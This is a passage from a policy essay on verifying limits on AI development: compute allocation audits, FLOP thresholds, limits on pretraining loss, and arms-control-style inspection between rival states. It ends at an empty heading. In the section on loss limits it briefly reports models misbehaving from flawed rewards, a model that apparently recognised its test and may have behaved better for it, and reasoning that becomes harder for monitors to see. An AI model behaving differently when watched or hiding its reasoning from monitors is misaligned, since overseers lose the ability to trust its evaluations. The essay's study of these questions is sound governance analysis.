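60,000 × 3.1 × 10²¹ ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP

That is 19 times the 10²⁵ FLOP limit in the earlier examples. A million chips is also a low figure for a leading company. Epoch AI estimated 1.7 million for OpenAI in 2025, and 6% of that is about 100,000. An audit with this error cannot enforce a limit on the size of a single training run, because the error is large enough to hide a very large run.

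The same audit would be much better at enforcing a limit on research as a whole. If a company reports 20% and the true share is 26%, it has 30% more compute for capabilities research than the cap allows, but still far less than the original 66%. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula by Ryan Greenblatt in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

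labor^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

If labor stays the same, cutting the share from 66% to 20% slows progress to (20/66)^0.45, or about 58%, of its former speed. If hidden compute raises the share to 26%, the speed is about 66%, which undoes a little under a fifth of the slowdown. The formula is only one possible model, and it probably understates the slowdown, because AI now does some of the labor and runs on the capped compute.

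Regulators could allow for the error by limiting reported shares to 14% to keep the true share below 20%. An honest company would then lose 30% of the research compute it could otherwise have used. Whether that is acceptable depends on how likely the companies are to cheat.

Growth in compute may be a bigger problem than the error. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You estimates Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. If a company's compute also grows fourfold in a year, 20% of the new total equals 80% of the old one. After about ten months, the company would be doing as much research as it did before the slowdown. A percentage cap still keeps research below what it would otherwise have been, but only a cap on the number of H100-equivalents would keep research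 from growing.

The error is also large compared with the smaller categories. Research that doesn't improve capabilities takes up 4% of compute in the example without a slowdown. With an error of six percentage points in that category, auditors might not be able to tell whether a company had doubled its safety research or stopped it.

How a company divides its compute matters if the purpose of the slowdown is to get more safety research done. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that can take extra safety compute from its customers or from its capabilities research. In the baseline case, taking it from customers and doing most of the safety work early lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the initial chance is 25%, it falls to 14%. Both results are within one percentage point of the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capabilities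 research. They depend on Gan's limits on how much service customers may lose and how long new capabilities may be delayed, so they don't show that a larger cut in capabilities research would be useless. But if most of the reduction in risk comes from safety compute, auditors would have to concentrate on one of the smallest figures in the company's report.

### Whether other limits need these reports

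*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that nearly every limit on AI research milder than switching off the chips requires verified reports of how companies divide their compute. A company could evade almost any limit by doing the forbidden work on compute that nobody monitors effectively. The auditor must therefore check that the compute it can see is being used as the company reports, and that the company has no other compute.

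One of Lifland's examples is a rule that a company must wait before using a new model for its own work. An auditor would have to distinguish internal jobs from customers' jobs and confirm that no internal job ran the restricted model. The auditor would also have to check that the company wasn't running its research through customer accounts or another company's models.

Lifland extends the argument to rules that require safeguards, such as monitoring of AI agents. A company could use hidden chips to run AI without the safeguards. A regulator also needs a way to respond when safeguards are missing, such as halting large training runs, and then has to verify the halt.

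Lifland is right that all these rules require a nearly complete account of a company's chips. But fewer of them require the full division into capabilities, safety and customers, which is the hardest part to audit. To enforce a ban on large training runs, an auditor only has to distinguish those runs from everything else. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, includes an even simpler option, a temporary pause during which companies must spend all their compute on inference. Lifland gives the argument "medium" confidence and considers publication less necessary than verification.

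A better reason to audit the full division of compute is that if a rule delays only training runs, researchers can keep improving their algorithms through smaller experiments. Lifland calls the resulting stock of unused improvements a "software overhang". It could cause a sudden jump in capabilities when the next large run is approved, and China could steal the improvements in the meantime. Preventing this means slowing the experiments too. An auditor then has to know what the experiments are for, because their size isn't enough to tell whether they improve capabilities or safety.

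### What companies have published and promised

Anthropic published a partial version of such a report, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, on 17 September 2026. It covers the share of Anthropic's AI research that AI performs, how well the company oversees AI agents, and how it allocates compute. Anthropic chose the last measure partly because compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

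For the week of 13 to 20 July, Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its AI research and development compute, and that research driven by AI took about 12%. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) notes that both figures are shares of the company's research compute, not of its total compute. If research took two-thirds of the total, safety work took about 4% of it, close to the share in Dean and Larsen's example. The figures are the company's own estimates and cover a single week, so they give little evidence of trends. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor the measurements.

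On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed a one-page accord at the White House. The companies promised "robust internal controls", an independent external auditor to assess whether they work, and a board committee to review the auditor's reports. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) adds that the text leaves open making these voluntary steps law. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) calls the accord the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls it the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence".

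Trump described the accord as "morally binding", but it contains no stated consequences for a company that ignores it, as The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) points out. In the deterrence condition from the beginning, a cheater who loses nothing when caught has P equal to R. The required chance of detection is then

(T − R) / (T − R) = 1

so even an excellent audit would not deter cheating. In practice, exposure would embarrass a company and might lead its competitors to abandon their own restraint, so P would be somewhat lower than R. Auditing internal controls is also a different job from checking how a company divides its compute. The congressman Ro Khanna welcomed the independent auditors but wants them to report to a federal agency instead of the company's leaders.

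In September 2026, Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier AI company give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. He called this the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down, and compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to giving this access without waiting for other companies.

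In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) included embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation. The others are risk assessments, testing and auditing, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing the frontier more generally. By then Anthropic had started working with embedded evaluators. Amodei still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable.

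Evaluators with this kind of access could help where logs are weakest, because someone who attends research meetings can learn what a project is for and may hear about work on another company's chips. But a small team cannot account for a million chips by talking to people, so it would still need the logs and some independent way to test them.

Legislation could also supply the penalties that the accord lacks. Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have complied with AI law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees, but thinks liability is not enough on its own. It would work particularly poorly for compute reports, because a company that secretly exceeds its research cap may not have harmed anyone yet, so a law would have to punish the false report itself.

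## What a compute limit misses

Even if a verifier knew exactly how many FLOP had gone into every model, governments would still not know what each model can do or how dangerous it is. Training compute is only a stand-in for capability and danger, and it becomes a worse one over time because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute.

### Where proposals put the limit

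Koopmanschap and Barten list the limits in four proposals from 2025. MIRI's draft treaty has the lowest, a ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Al Ramiah and colleagues, sets the ban at 10²⁵. *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human*, by Aguirre, both set it at 10²⁷. The last column of the table converts each ban into H100s running at 40% utilization.

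| Proposal | Ban above (FLOP) | Licensing or monitoring above (FLOP) | H100s that would reach the ban in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | 10²⁴ | 10²² | 320 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | None listed | 3,200 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 320,000 |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 320,000 |

The limits differ a thousandfold mainly because the proposals have different purposes. MIRI wants to halt progress toward superintelligence while people keep using today's AI, so its limit has to be below what frontier models already use. Miotti et al. and Aguirre set a ceiling to prevent systems much more powerful than today's, and would use licensing between 10²⁵ and 10²⁷. Nobody knows how much compute makes a model dangerous, so all four numbers are judgments.

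*A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* set the same limit on total compute, but they also limit processing speed, which can matter more. *A Narrow Path* limits speed to 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, the peak speed of about 10,000 H100s. If that limit applies to the training cluster, a run at 40% utilization would need almost eight years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, and in one year it would reach only 1.3 × 10²⁶. The speed limit in *Keep the Future Human* is ten times higher, so the same run could reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about nine and a half months.

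### Thresholds as a first filter

The debate over compute thresholds started with domestic regulation. A US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended such rules in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They argued that training compute correlates with capability and risk, that developers can estimate it before training begins, and that outsiders can verify it. No other measure they considered had all these advantages.

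Heim and Koessler defended compute thresholds only as a first filter. A model above the threshold would get closer scrutiny, such as tests and a risk assessment, and the results, not compute alone, would determine what safeguards it needed. They also thought regulators should update the thresholds as the technology changed.

In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker concluded that governments' use of compute thresholds at the time was shortsighted and likely to fail. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that nobody can reliably predict which abilities will appear at which scale. No model then in use met the American threshold, so the rule addressed hypothetical future models more than the harms of existing ones.

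Both papers treat compute as an imperfect proxy for risk, and how much this matters depends on what the threshold triggers. Mistakes are tolerable when the threshold is used as a filter, because the developer of a harmless model above it has to do some tests and paperwork, and regulators can add other criteria to catch dangerous models below it. Mistakes are much more serious when the threshold is used as a ban. Developers can legally train a dangerous model just below the limit, and a harmless one just above it is a violation that might end the agreement. Heim and Koessler's defense therefore gives little support to a treaty that relies on a FLOP limit alone.

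### Frontier models below 10²⁶ FLOP

Hooker's concern about a changing relationship has looked better founded since 4 December 2026, when Anthropic published its chief science officer's article *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), which covers the article and a post by Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish. They include models that advanced the frontier, which outsiders had usually assumed needed more compute.

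The statement covers most of the released models, so a few could exceed the threshold, and it does not cover the stronger models that Anthropic has kept for internal use. It also applies to single training runs, so it leaves out the compute used for experiments. It does include reinforcement learning, as McCandlish clarified in a post cited in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong. In that discussion, Vladimir Nesov notes that the wording is consistent with Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10²⁶.

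Kaplan also forecast that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without deliberately slowing its research or ever exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need it. If the forecast is right, a limit on the size of each run could have almost no effect on a developer's progress, but a limit on its total research compute would still slow it down.

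California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP to define a frontier model. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish says that relying on this threshold alone has already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, outside the rules. Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵ FLOP. McCandlish expects this change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because the company believes it trains models more efficiently than they do.

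A lower threshold covers more companies. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports an objection from David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, that a draft federal bill with a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would eventually cover small startups. This seems plausible, because a run of that size takes about 6.9 million H100-hours at 40% utilization, which costs about $14 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour.

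SB 27, a California bill introduced on 8 December, avoids this problem by adding a second test. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) explains that the bill's limits apply only to developers that have trained a model above 10²⁵ FLOP and spent more than $1 billion on frontier research and development in the past 12 months. These developers could use only a set percentage of their compute for frontier research, and would have to wait before using a new model to automate that research. The FLOP threshold only helps to identify the companies, which is close to the role that Heim and Koessler had in mind.

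### How quickly a fixed limit loses its effect

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes software progress as a reduction in the training compute needed for the same capability, through better algorithms or data. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), estimated that this efficiency grows about sixfold a year. If a capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, a developer with 90 days and 40% utilization needs about 32,000 H100s to reach it. After t years, the number is

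32,000 / 6ᵗ

| Years from now | FLOP for the same capability | H100s needed for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 32,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 5,400 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 900 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 150 |

After about eight months, the number falls below 10,000, roughly the size of the smallest site that satellite images reliably reveal. At the same rate, efficiency improves in less than four years by a factor of 1,000, which is the ratio between MIRI's limit and Aguirre's.

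The eight-month figure depends on the length of the run as well as the rate of progress. A violator willing to train for nine and a half months could already reach 10²⁶ FLOP with 10,000 H100s, and would need fewer chips if they were newer. But if efficiency grew only threefold a year, the requirement would take about 13 months to fall below 10,000 chips.

The rate could also be much higher than sixfold for a developer catching up with a capability somebody else has already reached. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a LessWrong post, suggests a rate of sixtyfold a year, which would shorten the eight months to about three and a half. But a reader objected that developers increasingly tune their models to the benchmarks, and that newer models are more likely to have seen the questions in training. The reply called these "important limitations", so sixtyfold is probably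 too high.

Small clusters may benefit less from algorithmic progress than these calculations assume. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements do little in a small training run and much more in a large one. In Davidson's invented example, a technique saves about 10% of training compute at 10²⁰ FLOP but makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵. A rate of progress measured on frontier models can therefore overstate how quickly a hidden project with a few hundred chips would catch up. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) found both kinds of improvement in experiments, and concludes that hardware controls are unlikely to stop progress of the kind that already helps small models.

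A limit on large training runs would not stop researchers from making these improvements, because many take very little compute to develop. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogs the innovations behind two openly released models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. One is FlashAttention, a faster way to carry out a central step in language models. Developing it took about 6.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which one H100 could supply in 18 days. Developing RMSNorm, which helps keep the numbers inside a model in a stable range, took the equivalent of four days on one H100. McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms.

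A fixed compute limit permits more capable models every year. Negotiators could lower the limit annually to compensate. Koopmanschap and Barten think that most of the verification system would still work, because inspectors check declared chips one by one and a registry tracks each new chip from the factory. The exception is the search for undeclared sites. More states and companies could also violate a lower limit, which would make it harder and more expensive to enforce than a fixed one. If the limit fell far enough, even small secret chip factories might become feasible.

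Defenders of compute monitoring can reply that the most advanced models will still need the most compute, since better algorithms help large developers too. A hidden project with 10,000 H100s has a hundredth of the compute of a declared developer with a million. If both start with the same algorithms, and algorithms become six times as efficient each year, the hidden project needs about 2.6 years to reach the developer's present level. Large developers may also find improvements sooner, because testing whether an algorithm scales often takes a lot of compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that most compute spending at AI companies goes to experiments, though a shortage of chips can push companies to invent more efficient methods, as it did with DeepSeek.

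This reply is convincing if the danger comes from being ahead, because a count of chips still shows who can lead. It is much less reassuring if a fixed level of capability is dangerous, such as enough skill to help someone make a biological weapon. During a pause, the leader stops but the hidden project continues, so it catches up at the end of the 2.6 years.

### What this means for Plan A

Anthropic's disclosure raised the question of whether plans based on monitored compute, such as Plan A from the AI 2040 website, can last long enough. Lifland and colleagues want SB 27 to buy time for a durable slowdown, and they cite Plan A and MIRI's draft treaty as examples.

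According to backslashN, Plan A would make algorithmic progress public, on the reasoning that all clusters large enough to use it would be monitored. The monitored projects would then have to make enough progress before smaller, unmonitored clusters become dangerous. backslashN worries that these smaller clusters are already dangerous or soon will be, and that Anthropic's figures are bad news for most agreements that rely on compute.

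The replies were less pessimistic. A user called 2001zhaozhao concluded that secret projects are easier than Plan A's designers had modeled, so the pause can't last as long. Frontier models take less compute than people thought, and algorithmic advances, which Plan A would force everyone to share, seem easier to make.

Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require. Suppose Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, which is Nesov's guess, and improvements discovered in 2026 have since made training three times as efficient. Training a model as good as Fable 5 would still take 10²⁶ FLOP, and training one as good as its successor, Fable 5.2, would take more.

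By Nesov's numbers, Plan A has some time, but not much. If the dangerous capabilities needed a run of 10²⁶ FLOP today, the starting point of the table above, they would reach the 10,000-chip line in about eight months. If they needed 10²⁷ FLOP, they would reach it in 23 months. The disclosure itself also matters. If Plan A's designers had overestimated the compute behind frontier models threefold, correcting the mistake would cut the estimated time available by about seven months under the same formula.

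That is a serious loss for a plan meant to provide a long pause, but it does not make monitoring useless. The disclosure does not show how many chips a state could hide, and a hidden project would need experiments as well as one successful run. It does weaken the case for publishing every algorithmic advance, since without publication a secret project would have to discover or steal the improvements it would get under Plan A.

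### What a training total leaves out

Models trained at the same time with the same number of FLOP can still differ greatly, partly because of reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 predicted text almost equally well after pretraining, but the finished models scored 127 and 149 on an index that combines many capability tests. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. MIRI's treaty has a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for training after pretraining, a tenth of its overall limit.

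An agreement also has to define what counts as a training run. Nesov thinks OpenAI and Anthropic both keep pretraining existing models instead of always starting from scratch. A compute total that covered only the latest stage would leave out most of the compute used to train such a model, so the verifier would need a record of all the model's training.

Training totals do not include the compute a finished model uses to produce answers. Models that reason before they answer often do better when they write more, and an answer with ten times as many tokens takes roughly ten times the compute or more. Compute also limits how many copies of a model can run at once. If 256 H100s can produce 385,000 tokens per second, as estimated earlier, a cluster of 10,000 could produce 15 million, enough for 150,000 AI agents writing 100 tokens a second each. Running that many could be far more consequential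 than running one, though the training total is the same. Limits on processing speed could cover this use, but they would also restrict ordinary services.

A developer can also train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, a method called distillation. If a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP supplies the data for one trained with 10²⁴, the second model's total is still 10²⁴, although it learned from a model that used 100 times as much compute. Negotiators could add the first model's compute to the second's total, but text written by AI models is now so common on the internet that almost every new model would have to count some compute from others, and nobody could say exactly how much.

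A compute limit also misses copied weights, because whoever has them can skip the training. An agreement can require better security and restrict future releases, but weights that are already public remain available to everyone, including states outside the agreement. They are also a starting point for further training. Even MIRI's limit of 10²³ FLOP for later stages of training would allow 32 H100s to run for 90 days. A compute limit can therefore delay when a capability first appears but has much less effect on how it spreads.

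The same amount of training can produce a model that follows its developer's instructions or one that deceives its users, depending on the data and on the behavior that training rewards.

### Limits on pretraining loss

An alternative is to limit a result of training instead of the compute that went into it. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed a measure of how well a model predicts text after pretraining. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. To calculate it, a tester gives the model text it has not seen and records the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is

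loss = average of −ln(probability of the correct token)

A model that always gave the correct token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69. Lower is better.

OpenAI measured its models' loss on a sample of its own code. GPT-4o had a loss of 0.904 and GPT-6.2 Astra had 0.761. If these figures use natural logarithms, the models typically gave the correct continuation a probability of 40% and 47%, respectively. An unreleased model from November had reached 0.732. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be.

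Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) includes the passage proposing this.

A major advantage of limiting loss rather than FLOP is that the limit still applies at the same point when better algorithms let developers reach a given loss with less compute. Developers can also measure loss before reinforcement learning begins, when they may not yet have tests for a model's new abilities.

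The limit could become relevant very soon. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. If the faster rate continued from the November model, OpenAI would reach a loss of 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in about four. This projection is rough because the faster trend covers less than a year of models.

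Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three problems with using it as a limit. The easiest to check is that it misses reinforcement learning. 机器之心 gives the figures for OpenAI's models, with capability scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
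| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Similarly, scores rose from 130 to 140.5 across three successive versions of Claude Sonnet while the loss stayed at about 0.279. This objection is strong because the loss figures come from OpenAI.

Kaplan also expects a limit on loss to make loss a less reliable measure. Developers could make their loss look worse without weakening the finished model, and this would cost them almost nothing because customers don't pay for a low loss. Lowering a model's score on capability tests, by contrast, would mean selling a worse product or lying about the results. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) agrees that developers could game the limit, but says competent auditors with access to the training methods and data would probably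 notice blatant cases. It adds that it may be unclear whether an unusual training method counts as gaming.

The remaining objection is that a cap on pretraining would push developers toward more intensive reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a mistake in what one of them rewards can teach a model to behave badly. In Anthropic's automated audits of four recent models with the same later training, the ones with stronger pretraining misbehaved less. The misbehavior score fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

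Those scores are weak evidence, as Kaplan partly acknowledges. They cover only four models from one company, and Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognize that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better for that reason. Stronger pretraining may also make models harder to monitor. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning. Kaplan replies that the models used as monitors would improve too, but nobody has shown that they would improve fast enough.

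Loss is also hard to compare between companies. Anthropic's strongest internal model has a loss of 0.225, less than a third of OpenAI's best figure, but this does not mean that the model is three times as good, because companies use different test data and split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word, which lowers its loss per token. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, suggests that changes within one company's family of models are the most important thing to track at first. Larsen and colleagues think that a third party could fairly easily create a shared test for all companies.

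Larsen and colleagues would support a limit on loss even in a simple form, but prefer other ways to slow AI down. They expect unused software improvements to build up while companies wait, creating a software overhang, unless the agreement also limits research on algorithms. Later training of existing pretrained models may alone be enough to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then find a way around the limit. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning, but add tests of finished models and measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to letting embedded evaluators test internal models.

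None of these measures removes the need to account for chips. To check a model's loss, an auditor has to run the model on the test data, or at least confirm that the operator ran the right model. Companies that want a common limit could arrange this. But a rival state could still keep a better model secret, and no test of declared models would detect it.

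## Getting rival states to accept inspection

Most of the checks described so far put inspectors or their instruments inside a rival's data centers and chip factories. The rival can refuse to let them in, as governments usually have. Arms control is rare even between states that would both have saved money by arming less. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) explains that the access one state needs to judge whether another is complying can also expose weaknesses that it could exploit in a later crisis or war. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies this argument to AI.

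### What inspection costs an honest state

The payoffs from the deterrence example can show this conflict. Undetected cheating was worth 10, mutual restraint 6 and getting caught 2, so the chance of detection had to be above 0.5. Suppose that having no agreement at all is also worth 2, and let L be the damage a state suffers from what inspectors learn about it. Honest and cheating states both suffer this damage, so it doesn't change whether cheating pays. But it does change whether a state should sign. The agreement is now worth 6 − L, and joining makes sense only if

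6 − L > 2

so L must be below 4. Negotiators therefore need a form of inspection that catches more than half of all violations and does less than 4 units of damage. If light inspection catches 30% at a cost of 1, and thorough inspection catches 70% at a cost of 5, there is no deal, although both states would prefer restraint to a race.

Coe and Vaynman argue that states are often in this position. Their evidence comes from Iraq's weapons programs after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. Iraq's fear of spying turned out to be justified. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the United Nations inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi military communications.

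For AI, L could be very large. A copy of a model's weights is worth as much as the training run that produced it, and an inspector could memorize an important algorithmic idea. The location of a data center and its power lines would help anyone planning an attack. Some of the chips may also be doing military work, which no government wants to show a rival. Yet if an agreement exempted military sites, a violator could hide a prohibited training run in one.

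### What confidential analysis can hide

The trusted clusters, hashes and random sampling described earlier are meant to lower L without lowering the chance of detection. In the example, a method that caught 60% of violations and did 2 units of damage would make a deal possible. The idea also has support in China. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by a research center at Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong writes that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. Amodo similarly argues in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that the US and China could slow down together without naive trust. Amodo builds verification tools, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

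These methods protect the contents of a workload much better than they protect its size and timing. To account for chip-hours, a verifier has to know how many chips a site has and when they are busy. That alone could reveal that a rival has started its largest training run yet. Encryption also can't hide what inspectors learn from interviews and site visits.

Daley's main argument is that fixing one of these problems can make another worse. Better AI analysis helps a verifier find violations in a given set of records, but also infer things the other side never agreed to disclose. The operator then wants to share less, which leaves more uncertainty, and domestic opponents of the agreement use that uncertainty to demand more access. This is a serious problem for keeping records for years so that inspectors can return with better tools. Inspectors who could learn little from a power recording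 in 2026 might learn a good deal about a model's design from the same recording in 2030.

Confidential analysis can therefore reduce L, probably by a lot for weights and customer data, but by much less for military activity and chip locations. No government has yet tested how much of L would remain.

### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the ban needed on-site inspections of suspicious tremors. According to Daley, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty.

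Daley describes both numbers, three and seven inspections a year, as political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept. Neither came from seismology. If 5% of a year's suspicious tremors had been secret tests and inspectors had chosen sites at random, three visits would have had a 14% chance of finding at least one test, and seven a 30% chance. Inspectors would have chosen the most suspicious tremors, so the true odds would have been better, but such a calculation gives no reason to treat seven visits as adequate and three as useless.

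In 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a complete ban on nuclear tests. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the only kind that required intrusive inspection, and both countries went on testing underground for nearly three decades. Negotiators on AI could easily make the same choice by limiting only data centers large enough for satellites to see. Such a treaty would be worth having if the dangerous work needs large sites, but it would cover less and less of that work as algorithms improve.

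The number of inspections could also make agreement difficult. Random searches for small hidden clusters could take thousands of visits a year in the United States alone. In 1963, soon after coming close to nuclear war over Cuba, the United States and the Soviet Union could not settle a difference of four inspections a year in their talks on a nuclear test ban.

### Inspectors at the factory gate

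Inspection worked much better under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles by June 1991, with inspectors from the other side watching. The treaty also let each side make short-notice visits to declared sites, up to 20 a year at first and eventually 10.

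The hardest problem was at Votkinsk, a Soviet factory that had assembled the banned SS-20 missile and was still making a permitted one, the SS-25. The first stages of the two looked much alike from outside. American inspectors therefore lived beside the plant and watched its gate around the clock, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a rocket factory in Utah. Vehicles large enough to carry an SS-20 had to stop for a check. The inspectors could measure the load, X-ray the missile's container, and have a few containers opened each year, but they could not move freely around the factory.

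This arrangement kept L low because inspectors could tell a banned missile from a permitted one with a few measurements at the gate, without needing to see how the missile was designed or where it would be aimed.

Gate monitoring would carry over well to chip factories, where inspectors want to count the chips that come out and can do so without learning how they work. It would work poorly at data centers because an H100 doing prohibited training is physically the same as one serving customers, whereas a banned missile differed physically from a permitted one. To tell the two uses apart, inspectors have to learn something about the computation, which is what has to be kept secret. The treaty also banned a whole class of missile, so finding a single one proved a violation. Under an agreement that allows training below a threshold, finding a training run would not by itself prove a violation.

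The strategic situation may differ even more. Daley notes that some nuclear agreements rested partly on parity, since each side could destroy the other whatever happened. If a lead in AI could become a lasting monopoly, the leading state would have much less reason to give it up. Daley therefore draws methods from arms control but doesn't treat it as evidence that AI rivals will want a deal.

Even the INF Treaty lasted only as long as both sides valued it. Its inspections ended in 2001, as scheduled. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned missile, which Russia denied, and in 2019 the United States withdrew from the treaty.

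### What Chinese and Western scholars propose together

An AI agreement needs verification methods that both governments can accept, so it matters who designs them. The Safe AI Forum published a paper by Shih and colleagues on 24 November 2026. Its twelve authors include scholars from China, the United States and elsewhere. They start by turning general goals into "concrete, checkable claims". One such claim would be that a particular training run stayed below 10²⁵ FLOP.

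Shih and colleagues describe three approaches to testing such claims, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. These seem to correspond roughly to inspectors and auditors, records that a verifier can test mathematically, and monitoring of chips and data centers. They treat the approaches as complementary but do not set out a timetable.

Harack and colleagues found that existing hardware is enough to verify some agreements, while others need major investment first. Baker and colleagues expect methods that rely on people to be ready before those based on chips and sensors. The two countries could therefore start with methods that rely on people and with site visits, add re-execution and network taps once these have survived serious attempts to defeat them, and add security features inside the chips last.

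Shih and colleagues have the modest stated aim of supporting dialogue and mutual learning before more capable AI makes more ambitious measures necessary. They say that practical arrangements will need further research, testing and talks with governments and industry. Chinese and Western academics have shown that they can agree on a framework, but they have no power to open data centers to inspectors.

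They also discuss how the two countries could do verification research that both would trust, which may be the easiest place to start. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) examines how joint safety research could leak sensitive information or give a rival chances to tamper, and concludes that verification mechanisms are among the more suitable topics. Two teams can try to break a network tap together without either bringing its best model. Each side could also look for hidden functions in a device it will later have to trust.

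### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

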